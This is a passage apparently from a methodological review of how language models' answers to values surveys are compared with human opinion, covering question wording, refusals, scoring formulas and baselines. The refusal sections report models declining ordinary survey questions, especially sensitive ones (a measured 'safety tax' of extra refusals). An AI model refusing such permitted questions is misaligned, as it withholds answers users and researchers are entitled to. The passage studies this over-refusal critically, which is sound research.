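Part of the mismatch between short and long answers may arise because Nair and Wang inferred values differently from each. However, they used the same method to compare long answers with one another, and in those the models were less stable on public issues such as crime and discrimination than on everyday dilemmas. They tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters, so larger models may be more stable. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a multiple-choice test predicts what a model will write when a user asks for a full explanation.

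### Why an unstable answer cannot be read as a value

Calling an answer a value, even as shorthand for a pattern of answers, implies that it will stay roughly the same when the question is reworded. Suppose a model rates divorce as 2 out of 10 under one wording and 8 under another. The average of 5 almost exactly matches the Egyptian average, so the model gets a nearly perfect score. But neither answer is close to 5, and another wording could produce a different answer, so the match is an accident of which wordings the researcher chose.

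Unstable answers can also create a gap in scores between topics. Suppose a model's average answer matches a country's average on both a harmless and a sensitive question, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The model always gives the same answer to the harmless question, but its answers to the sensitive one are 3 points too high or 3 points too low, depending on the wording. If the researcher scores each answer separately by how close it is to the country's average, the model gets 1.00 on the harmless question and 0.67 on the sensitive one. The lower score comes from changes in wording, not from a consistent lean away from that country's values.

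When a researcher compares response distributions, a model whose answers jump between 1 and 10 with the wording may look like a divided society, even though that society's answers vary because people hold different opinions. Pooling answers across wordings can therefore make the model seem to narrow the range of opinions less than it does.

Some instability is normal in people too, as the study by Moore and colleagues showed, so requiring identical answers from a model would be too strict. Stability isn't sufficient either, because a model that always picks the middle option, always answers yes or always refuses is perfectly stable, as is a base model that always divides its probability evenly.

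### A protocol for asking the questions

1. Run neutral, persona and observer framing, and report a separate score for each. Choose the main one beforehand according to the aim of the test. An average of the three would mix a model's default answers with its predictions about other people.

2. Ask every question in English and in the local language, using the survey's own translation where there is one. Include the harmless control questions in both languages. If the score falls equally on sensitive and harmless questions, the cause is probably language ability or the translation, and it has nothing to do with sensitivity.

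3. Keep the survey's wording for the main score, because that is what people answered, and add at least four paraphrases to test stability. Have native speakers check that the meaning is the same. Moore and colleagues removed three of 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics for subtle changes, such as the difference between asking whether a government "should" offer undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship and whether doing so is its responsibility.

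4. Change the order of the options. Shuffle them if they have no natural order, and reverse them if they form a scale. Then compare the answers themselves. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options, each model's scores across countries correlated at 0.966 or higher with the original scores. That shows that the ranking of countries was stable, but every score could have fallen by the same amount without affecting the correlation.

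5. Repeat each prompt about ten times at a fixed sampling setting, and spend any remaining budget on more wordings. Suppose answers typically vary by 1.5 points between wordings and by 0.5 points between repetitions of one wording. A hundred repetitions of a single wording leave an uncertainty of 1.5 points, while 20 repetitions of each of five wordings reduce it to about 0.7.

6. Collect open-ended answers to the same questions, at the length users would normally see. Have people classify the position in a sample of them, and check any judge model against those classifications. If the open-ended answers often contradict the multiple-choice ones, the alignment score describes only the multiple-choice format.

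7. Report the variation separately for each sensitivity tier, divided into variation between wordings, between option orders and between repetitions. With three framings, two languages, five wordings, two orders and ten repetitions, each question produces 600 answers for one country. These are not 600 independent pieces of evidence, so calculate the margin of error by resampling questions and wordings. If the gap between tiers is no larger than that margin, the test has not shown that the model does worse on sensitive topics.

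## Handling refusals

Some responses to a value question contain no answer. The model may write that it has no opinions, call the topic too sensitive, or discuss it without choosing an option. Researchers often exclude these responses when calculating an alignment score, and excluding them can change the score considerably.

Refusals are still common in some recent models. In the European test by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer in 20.8 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.2 in 12.2 per cent. The figure was 4.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4.

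### Why dropping refusals changes the score

Suppose a model would score 0.8 on each of five mild questions and 0.4 on each of five contentious ones. It answers all the mild questions but refuses four of the contentious ones. It averages 0.73 on the six questions it answers, but would have averaged 0.60 on all ten. The answered questions are a biased sample because refusals are related to how well the model would have matched people's answers.

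The error can also go the other way. When Wightman and colleagues dropped the eight questions that at least one model had always refused, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's hardly changed, from 0.746 to 0.745. The gap between them grew from 0.139 to 0.164, although neither model's answers had changed. The original scores weren't strictly comparable either, because each covered only the questions that model had answered.

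Refusals can be the main difference in how a model treats two groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. The researchers then ran seven automated bias detection tools, first without the refusals and then with them. Most of the tools that could tell biased responses from unbiased ones reported a smaller difference between the nationalities when refusals were included, because they rated a polite refusal as unbiased. As a result, the group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better. For the same reason, a value test needs to measure refusals separately.

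### Recognising a refusal

A researcher who reads only the probabilities of the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did, gets an answer even when the model's full response would be a refusal. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the written response on 414 of the same Pew questions. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the two differed in up to 66 per cent of cases, and refusals were a major cause. For the 70B version, they differed in 13 per cent. These models are old, but the check is still worth making. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends reading the written answer whenever the rate of mismatch is unknown.

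Searching the text for phrases such as "I can't" can miss refusals. In responses to a second set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues' original search missed 20 of 91 refusals because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. After the correction, they found that Llama refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans, up from the 1.15 times that the original search would have shown.

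Zahraei and colleagues detected refusals by combining a phrase search with a judge model, Gemma 3 4B, which was also one of the models they tested. Three people read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 of them, or 27 per cent, contained an answer. In a typical case, the model wrote that it had no data but would estimate 3. An automatic screen that largely agreed with the human readers flagged 36.5 per cent of all the labelled refusals as probable errors. The readers did not look at responses that the judge had labelled as answers, so their check does not measure how many refusals the judge missed.

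Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for responses that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. In their first set of prompts, the two models that never refused wrote such disclaimers in 10 of 120 responses about Americans and 1 of 120 about North Koreans, so hedging and refusing can affect different groups. A fourth category is useful for off-topic or unreadable responses, which often show a lack of ability rather than caution. People should check a sample from every category, including the apparent answers.

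### Excess refusal on sensitive questions

The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from Zahraei and colleagues' study of the Middle East and North Africa, which covered 16 countries and based its sensitivity tiers on safety training. On average, the 17 fully instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the benign ones. The researchers call this excess of 11.5 percentage points the "safety tax".

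On average, the 26 models, including base models and models from intermediate stages of training, refused sensitive questions 7.3 points more often than benign ones. This excess fell to 6.2 points when the researchers relabelled the responses that their screen had flagged, and the number of models with an excess fell from 21 to 19. The correction could matter much more for individual models, such as FANAR, a small Arabic model that tends to give long, hedged responses, whose excess dropped from 20.5 points to 1.9. The average result therefore looks fairly solid, but a single model's refusal rate is less reliable.

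Excess refusal varied widely between models. ALLaM 7B, a model trained specifically for Arabic, had the highest, at 37.6 points. GPT-5 had -2.9 points, so it refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones. With observer framing, GPT-5 also had the study's highest score on sensitive questions, 0.756. Safety training therefore does not inevitably cause high excess refusal. Excess refusal also did not clearly depend on model size. Among 17 models whose size is public, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

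All the models except GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the averages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Wightman and colleagues found that some of these systems still refuse often, but they asked no harmless control questions, so their results can't show that the systems refuse more often on sensitive topics.

### How much refusals could change a score

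The final version of OLMo 3 32B, one of the open models, refused 35.7 per cent of the sensitive questions when Zahraei and colleagues used persona framing in English. On the rest it scored 0.667. The score for one answer is

score = 1 − |answer − country's average| / length of the scale

so 1 means that the answer equals the average, and 0 means that the two are at opposite ends of the scale.

If a researcher drops the refusals, the model's score is 0.667. If each refusal counts as zero, the score is 0.643 × 0.667, or 0.43. If each refusal counts as a perfect match, the score is 0.43 + 0.357, or 0.79. The model's score on all the sensitive questions could therefore be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.79, depending on how it would have answered the ones it refused.

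The distance between these bounds equals the share of questions refused, just as the width of the range for Kazakhstan's missing survey answers equaled the share missing. Assuming that the missing values resemble the observed ones gives a single number, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that this assumption may not be credible. It is especially doubtful for refusals, which tend to be concentrated in particular topics.

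Bounds are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up for this reason. A range of 0.36 is too wide to rank most models.

A researcher can sometimes narrow the range without guessing, because even the worst possible answer may score above zero. The average Egyptian answer on divorce is about 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, so the worst possible answer is 10, which scores 0.44. If the worst possible scores on the refused questions averaged 0.30, OLMo's lower bound would rise from 0.43 to 0.54. The gain will be small on topics where a society is almost unanimous, including some of the most sensitive ones. On terrorism, for example, the average is 1.1 and the worst answer scores 0.01.

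Scoring refusals as zero and reporting only the resulting score is also misleading. It treats a model that declines to say whether Libyans find homosexuality justifiable as if it had said they always do. If the purpose is to find out how often users get an answer, the refusal rate shows that directly.

The bounds also affect conclusions about training. The table gives results for OLMo 3 32B at four training stages. Direct preference optimisation is a form of preference tuning, and the last stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The bounds are calculated from the published refusal rates and scores.

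| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score on answers given | Bounds for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 to 0.79 |

Zahraei and colleagues emphasise that refusals nearly quadrupled after instruction tuning while accuracy did not fall. They conclude that the later stages mostly taught the model to withhold answers and did little damage to what it had already learned. But the base model had already failed to answer a fifth of the questions, presumably by continuing the prompt instead. The largest increase came in the last stage, so preference tuning was not the only source of refusals.

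The steady score on the answers given is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that learned to refuse the questions it would get wrong could keep a steady score even if its answers were getting worse. Comparing the same questions at every stage avoids part of this problem. For the smaller OLMo 3 7B, Zahraei and colleagues looked only at cases that all four versions had answered, and the score rose from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after preference tuning. This suggests that training did not harm accuracy on those questions, but the comparison leaves out any question that at least one version refused.

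Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Algeria had the lowest score on sensitive questions, 0.532, and Palestine had the highest, 0.731. Models also refused most often for Palestine, at 35.2 per cent. Zahraei and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent Palestinian opinion well but decline to state it. The models may also have refused the harder questions. The bounds for Palestine run from 0.47 to 0.83, so its score on all the sensitive questions could be lower than Algeria's 0.532 on answered questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that a model answered for both countries.

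### What a model's probabilities show when it refuses

The most striking claim Zahraei and colleagues make is that models often come closer to human opinion when they refuse than when they answer. On sensitive questions, the answers that models gave scored 0.690, the lowest of the three tiers. The researchers calculated a corresponding score of 0.718 for the refused questions, using the models' internal probabilities:

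1. Take the probabilities that the model computed for the first token of its refusal.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the answer options so that they add up to one, as Santurkar and colleagues did.
3. Multiply each option's number by its probability and add up the results. This gives the answer that the model would give on average if it had to choose an option.
4. Compare that number with the country's average, using the same formula as for ordinary answers.

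Suppose that on a four-point question the model gives option 1 a probability of 0.02, option 2 0.03, option 3 0.09 and option 4 0.06. It gives the other 0.80 to words that begin a refusal, such as "I". Rescaled to sum to 100 per cent, the four options have 10, 15, 45 and 30 per cent, and the average answer is 2.95. If the country's average is 2.5, the distance is 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the score is 1 − 0.45/3 = 0.85.

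Comparing whole distributions also showed that the models' probabilities were closer to the human answers on questions they refused than on those they answered. Zahraei and colleagues measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 0.259 for refused questions and 0.320 for answered ones.

The researchers checked whether first-token probabilities matched the model's written answers in nearly 600,000 answered cases. The model chose the most probable option in 92.5 per cent of them, a much closer match than Wang and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B. Refusals cannot be checked this way because there is no written answer to compare. In the example above, the model put four fifths of the probability on refusing, so the score depends entirely on the remaining fifth.

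The method is also too noisy to show much about how a model would have answered any single question. Zahraei and colleagues relabelled the options on the 29 sensitive questions for one model, Tulu 3 8B. Reversing the numbers changed a question's internal score by 0.147 on average, and replacing them with letters changed it by 0.099. Yet refused and answered cases, compared within each question, differed by only 0.025. Averaging over many questions cancels some of the error from relabelling, but not all of it. Reversing the numbers raised the average score by 0.070, nearly three times the difference the researchers were trying to detect. The comparison is still valid if relabelling shifts refused and answered cases equally, but a test of one model can't establish that.

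A good internal score does not necessarily reflect knowledge of a country either. A model that is unsure and spreads its probability evenly over four options has an average answer of 2.5, which scores 0.83 if the country's average is 3.0. Zahraei and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities at refusal favoured the majority answer in the country named in the prompt over the majority answers in other countries. For most models, the probabilities favoured that country's answer only slightly or not at all. The evidence that refusals conceal accurate knowledge of particular countries is therefore weak, even if the models' probabilities are closer to opinion in the region as a whole.

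The result also depends on which questions count as sensitive. On the wider tier of 222 questions, the difference in average scores was zero. The distributions at refusal were still closer to people's answers than those on answered questions, but by less than on the narrower set of 29. Zahraei and colleagues infer that the effect is limited to topics that safety training directly targets. They may be right, but testing this would require an independently chosen list of such topics.

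Two other findings support their interpretation. When they removed the responses their screen had flagged as mislabelled, the difference on the 29 questions grew from 0.025 to 0.030. They could also make some models refuse more or less often by altering the models' internal processing, which suggests that refusing is partly separate from forming an answer.

Even taken at face value, the difference would barely affect an overall score. If OLMo 3 32B's refused questions all scored 0.718, its score for the whole tier would rise from 0.667 to 0.685. The missing answers matter more to users than this change in the score.

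### Suppression and representational bias

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may fail to reproduce a society's opinions. In suppression, the model's internal probabilities resemble the human answers, but it declines to answer. In representational bias, the model answers readily, but what it has learned makes its answer differ from the human reference. A different prompt might overcome suppression, but the researchers expect that only different training data would correct representational bias.

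The researchers classified 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppression, nine as representational bias and nine as well matched, based on how often models refused a question and how well the answers they did give matched people's. Suppression is defined by internal probabilities, which this classification didn't use, so "often refused, but accurate when answered" would be a more literal name for the first group. A clustering algorithm separated the often-refused questions from the rest without a preset threshold, but the researchers chose the line between representational bias and a good match themselves. A mismatch can also have causes other than representational bias, such as a poor translation.

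Results by topic show how easily the two categories can mislead:

| Topic | Questions | Refused | Score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

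In Zahraei and colleagues' results, models often refuse LGBTQ questions and readily answer gender-equality questions, but they score 0.58 on both. The paper nevertheless describes their LGBTQ answers as reasonably accurate and their gender-equality answers as poor. Domestic violence is a better example of suppression, because models refused more than a quarter of those questions and matched people well on the rest.

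Both problems can affect the same question. If a developer made a model stop refusing LGBTQ questions, users in the region might get more answers that differ from local opinion, but three questions are too few to be sure.

### What observer framing recovers

Asking a model to predict people's answers (observer framing) instead of role-playing a person (persona framing) reduces refusals. In English, the 26 models refused an average of 24.1 per cent of sensitive questions with persona framing, 21.8 per cent with neutral framing and 17.6 per cent with observer framing. For example, a version of OLMo 3 7B refused to say, as a Jordanian, whether university matters more for boys than for girls. When asked how an average Jordanian would respond, it chose 3 on a four-point scale, which is the Jordanian average.

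Observer framing raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.694 compared with persona framing. But it also narrowed the spread of answers, which raised the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers from 0.435 to 0.451. Observer framing would therefore be slightly worse for estimating how divided Jordanians are.

Zahraei and colleagues predicted that if observer framing released answers that models were holding back, the probabilities at the remaining refusals would no longer look unusually accurate. Their results on sensitive questions matched this prediction. With persona framing, the probabilities at refusal were closer to human opinion than those behind the answers given, and with observer framing they were further away. Neither of the other tiers showed this reversal. The reversal is some of their better evidence for suppression, although it relies on the same noisy measure.

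To test whether observer framing improves the answers themselves, a researcher should compare only the questions that the model answered with both framings. Predictions from observer framing also can't replace missing answers in a test of the model's default values.

### Reporting refusals with the score

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the score on the answers given. A value test should also include bounds on the score over all questions, separately for each country and sensitivity tier. The entry for OLMo 3 32B would give a refusal rate of 35.7 per cent on sensitive questions, a score of 0.667 on the rest, and bounds of 0.43 and 0.79 on all of them.

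The same three figures for harmless questions show whether refusals could explain a gap between tiers. Suppose the model refused 10 per cent of the harmless questions and scored 0.75 on the rest. The bounds are then 0.675 and 0.775, which both lie within the range for the sensitive questions. The lower score on sensitive questions could therefore come from which questions the model refused, so the researcher should not claim that the model matches people less well on sensitive topics in general.

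A researcher comparing several models can also score them on only the questions that all of them answered. The report should list the excluded questions and count them by tier, because one model that refuses often can remove most of the sensitive tier from the comparison.

Researchers who ask a model the same question repeatedly also need a rule for how many valid answers are enough. Wightman and colleagues kept a question in the test if every model gave at least one valid answer. Under this rule, a model that refuses 19 times and answers once would appear to have a view on the question, just as a model that always answers would. If researchers publish the number of valid answers to each question, readers can see which scores are based on very few. Researchers can also test a stricter rule, such as requiring at least ten valid answers, to see whether the result changes.

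## Scoring when people disagree among themselves

The usual formulas for turning valid answers into an alignment score handle disagreement among people differently. Some give lower scores on contested questions than on uncontested ones, and others give higher scores, even when the model does equally well on both. Because people often disagree about sensitive topics, part of a score gap between sensitivity tiers can come from the formula rather than the model.

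### Five scores for the same answers

Suppose that 40 per cent of people answer 1 on a four-point question, 30 per cent answer 2, 20 per cent answer 3 and 10 per cent answer 4, so the average is 2.0. One model always answers 1 and another always answers 2. A third model, when asked the question repeatedly, gives the four answers in the same proportions as people.

Exact match is the chance that the model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen person:

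exact match = sum over the options of (share of people × share of the model's answers)

The model that always answers 1 scores 0.40, because 40 per cent of people chose 1.

Partial credit also rewards near misses on an ordered scale:

partial credit = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (highest option − lowest option)

If the model answers 2 and a person chose 4, the model scores 0.33 for that comparison. Its overall score is the average over all its answers and all the people.

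Distance from the mean is the score that Zahraei and colleagues used, except that here the model's answers are averaged first:

score = 1 − |model's average − people's average| / (highest option − lowest option)

Some researchers square the difference, so that large errors count for more.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two response distributions option by option and ignores the order of the options. If *p* is the share of people who chose an option, *q* the share of the model's answers that fell on it, and *m* the average of the two, then

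divergence = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The result measures how much a single answer reveals about whether a person or the model gave it. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when people and the model never choose the same option. A related measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares *p* with *q* directly instead of comparing each with their average. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) avoids KL divergence because it becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people chose.

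Wasserstein distance does take order into account. It is the smallest number of steps along the scale, per answer, that would turn the model's distribution into people's:

distance = sum over the options of |share of people at or below it − share of the model's answers at or below it| / (highest option − lowest option)

In the example, 40, 70 and 90 per cent of people are at or below options 1, 2 and 3. For the model that always answers 1, all three figures are 100 per cent. The differences add up to one step, which is a third of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score is one minus this fraction, averaged over questions. If the options have no order, as in a list of political parties, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use total variation instead. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between *p* and *q*, or the share of answers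 that would have to change for the two to match.

The five scores rank the three models differently:

| Score | Always answers 1 | Always answers 2 | Varies as people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Partial credit (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the mean (higher is better) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 |
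| Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 |

Only Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance rank the model that reproduces people's opinions first without a tie. Partial credit ranks it last. Of the other models, Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the best score to the one that always answers 1, the most popular option, while Wasserstein distance gives it to the one that always answers 2, which is closer to most people's answers.

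*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is normally the square root of the divergence. Here that average would be 0.48 for both of the models whose answers never vary, even though they miss people's answers in different ways, so it is better to report the two numbers separately.

### The agreement ceiling

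If people split 90 to 10 on a question, the most common answer matches 90 per cent of them. If they split 40/30/20/10, it matches 40 per cent. These are the agreement ceilings for exact match. A model that gives each answer as often as people do scores lower, because its answer and a random person's answer often differ by chance. It matches 82 per cent of the time on the first question (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 30 per cent on the second.

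| | People split 90/10 | People split 40/30/20/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement ceiling | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Model that varies as people do | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Raw score of a tested model | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Raw score as a share of the ceiling | 94% | 95% |
| Distance covered from guessing to the ceiling | 88% | 87% |

The tested model reaches the same share of the highest possible score on both questions, although its raw scores of 0.85 and 0.38 make it look far worse on the contested one. The last row also corrects for guessing, as the comparison of Korean scores did. This is usually the better correction, because guessing alone reaches 56 per cent of the highest possible score on the first question and 63 per cent on the second.

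With either correction, exact match still penalises a model for varying its answers. The model whose answers vary as people's do gets 91 per cent of the ceiling on the first question but only 75 per cent on the second, so it appears to do worse when people disagree. Exact match is therefore suitable for testing whether a model can name the most common answer, but is a poor measure of whether it reproduces a range of opinions.

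Partial credit also has a ceiling, 0.73 in the four-point example, which a model reaches by always giving the median answer. When a model always gives the same answer, its Wasserstein distance is one minus its partial credit, so that distance can't fall below 0.27 in the example. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared each answer with one respondent's reply, so both of their scores had lower ceilings on questions that divide Egyptians or Americans.

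A ceiling estimated from few people will be too high. If a group is evenly split between two options but a survey reaches only ten of its members, the more popular answer in the sample will average 62 per cent instead of 50. With 1,200 people, it will average about 51 per cent. The error is small enough to ignore with national samples, but not with small subgroups. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a similar bias in ceilings calculated from a few annotators.

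*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) instead estimates lower and upper bounds on the ceiling. Ten people judged each set of sentence pairs. The researchers got the lower bound by predicting each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine, and the upper bound by including that person's own vote in the majority. The same procedure would work for a small group of survey respondents.

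### When the average is nobody's answer

Scoring by distance from the mean has the opposite fault. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and half answer 10. The mean is 5.5, so a model that always answers 5 scores 1 − 0.5/9, or 0.94, although nobody gave that answer. A model that always answers 1, as half the country did, scores 0.50.

The other measures give quite different results for the model that always answers 5: an exact match of 0, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 1 (the worst possible), and a Wasserstein distance of 0.50. Partial credit can't distinguish between answers to this question, because every answer from 1 to 10 earns exactly 0.50.

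Scoring by distance from the mean also makes contested questions look easier. A model that picks numbers from 1 to 10 at random, with each answer scored separately, gets 0.72 on average when people's average is 5.5, but 0.50 when everyone answers 1. Such a model would therefore score higher on a sensitive tier full of divisive questions than on a tier full of questions on which people are unanimous. With exact match, disagreement lowers the score of any model that reliably picks the popular answer. The choice of formula can therefore decide which tier appears to match worse.

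Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, give a real example of a model that stays in the middle. They asked three small models how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. When Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90 per cent of its answers were 5. Among real Americans in that group, 37 per cent chose 10. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers was 0.365. An answer of 5 would score a respectable 0.81 out of 1 if it were compared only with the average for all Americans, 6.7.

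A researcher can locate this kind of error by splitting the mismatch into the difference between the averages and the difference in spread, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) does. In the invented country, the averages differ by 0.5 points, but people's answers have a standard deviation of 4.5 and the model's have a standard deviation of zero. A prompt that moves the model's answer from 5 to 5.5 would make the averages match without bringing the model any closer to what people think.

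### How much the choice of score matters in practice

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested how such choices affect results. Libovický put 143 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The models gave either a number alone or a step-by-step justification followed by a number. He generated answers with both greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the answer is the same every time, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers vary.

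The table shows how far two of the models' answers were from Americans' answers when he asked in English. He used the mean-squared difference, which compares answers with people's average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the KL divergence, which compares distributions of answers. Lower scores mean a closer match on both measures.

| Model and prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampling | KL, greedy | KL, sampling |
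|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3 8B, justification first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, justification first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |

For comparison, the squared difference between Americans and Britons is 0.009, and between Germans and Iranians it is 0.069. With justifications and sampling, Mistral was about as far from Americans as Czechs are from Germans (0.024). With greedy decoding and the same prompt, it was almost three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians. Some of the improvement from sampling may be an artifact of averaging, because varied answers tend to average out near the middle of the scale, where many national averages lie.

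The two measures can also give conflicting results. When Llama 3 gave only a number, sampling improved its squared difference but made its KL divergence much worse. When it gave justifications and was sampled, its squared difference from Americans was smaller than the difference between Germans and Iranians, but its KL divergence was more than three times the German-Iranian one (0.44). The correlation between the two measures was 0.465 across all the models, languages and countries, but 0.832 for Mistral and only 0.276 for Llama 3. Libovický calls the overall correlation weak. That slightly overstates the disagreement, because the rank correlation was 0.717 and the measures often ordered results similarly.

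Libovický recommends asking for a justification and collecting at least 100 samples. Asking for a justification doesn't help every model, since EuroLLM's squared difference from Americans rose from 0.059 to 0.125 when it gave justifications with sampling. The sample size recommendation is better supported. Estimates of the squared difference settled at about 100 samples, though estimates of the KL divergence needed several hundred. The question protocol given earlier yields 100 answers for each framing and language, which is enough for averages but possibly not for whole distributions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect sizes may differ in current models.

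### Whether the answers hang together

All of these measures score one question at a time, so they miss how a person's answers to different questions fit together. Suppose that half of a country's people accept both divorce and abortion and the other half reject both. A model simulates 1,000 people from this country, and each has a 50 per cent chance of accepting either practice, independently of the other. The model matches the country's distribution on both questions, but about 500 of its simulated people accept one practice and reject the other, which nobody in the country does.

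Libovický's test calculates the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, first across survey respondents and then across repeated runs of a model. In each run, the model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, so that the run could be treated as one respondent. He then reduced the difference between the two tables of correlations to one number, the self-correlation distance. Between pairs of countries, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral, which had come closest to Americans on single questions, had a distance of 1.62 from them because its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

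According to Libovický, models were always further from people than countries are from each other. But his appendix shows some exceptions, such as Llama 3, whose distance from Chinese respondents was 0.89 when he asked in German, within the range of distances between countries. It is also unclear what the correlations between a model's runs represent. People's answers are correlated because each person brings the same outlook to every question, but a model may only be staying consistent with what it wrote earlier in the conversation.

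Williams and colleagues examined joint agreement across groups instead of across runs. They had Phi-3 Mini, a small 2024 model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times each for ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives. In one condition, a prompt described the group. In the other, they used versions of the model that other researchers had trained on each group's Reddit posts. They then checked whether answers to pairs of questions rose and fell together across the ten groups in the same way for the model as for people.

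| | Mean distance on single questions (lower is better) | Match with people's correlations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on each group's posts | 0.198 | 0.090 |
| Model prompted with a persona | 0.219 | 0.158 |
| Survey answers shuffled between groups | – | -0.004 |
| One half of the respondents against the other | – | 0.999 |

Training gave a better match on single questions, and prompting gave a better match on the relationships between questions. The results of both methods were far closer to shuffled data than to real people. The difference between the methods is less clear than it appears in the table, because a second measure, based on the size of the correlations as well as their pattern, put the trained model slightly ahead on these questions. Each correlation is also based on only ten group averages, and the groups overlap.

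Joint agreement matters most when a model stands in for whole respondents, for instance in a study of whether religious people are also less tolerant of divorce. A researcher who only wants to know how many Egyptians accept divorce does not need it.

### Comparing models with simple baselines

An alignment score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler method would have done. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with several such methods, using 10 questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each predicted a person's answers from traits such as age, sex and education.

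The main baseline was a lookup table. Chen and colleagues took half of the respondents and recorded the most common answer among people of each description, then used it to predict the answers of people with the same description in the other half. On the American questions, the lookup was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and the best model equalled it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 per cent. On the World Values Survey, the lookup was right 38.8 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17.0 to 24.9 per cent when they gave a single answer. The lookup probably did worse on this survey because the highest achievable accuracy is lower, since 11 of its 16 questions have ten options and the American questions have two to four.

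The models' shortfall looks larger under exact match than under other measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact answer 23.6 per cent of the time on the World Values Survey, well below the lookup's rate. But its answers were off by 1.84 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the lookup, so most of its extra misses must have been close to the right answer.

The results also changed when Chen and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers. Sonnet's Jensen-Shannon divergence from people was 0.274 when it gave single answers and 0.037 when it gave a probability for each option. A model can reproduce the overall spread of opinion quite well and still predict individuals poorly. It can also exaggerate differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67 per cent of the variation in the models'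 answers.

Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a model playing a person adds no information beyond the person's demographics, because the lookup had learned from tens of thousands of answers to the test questions. The comparison shows that a model is a poor substitute for existing survey data, but not how useful it would be where no one has done a survey.

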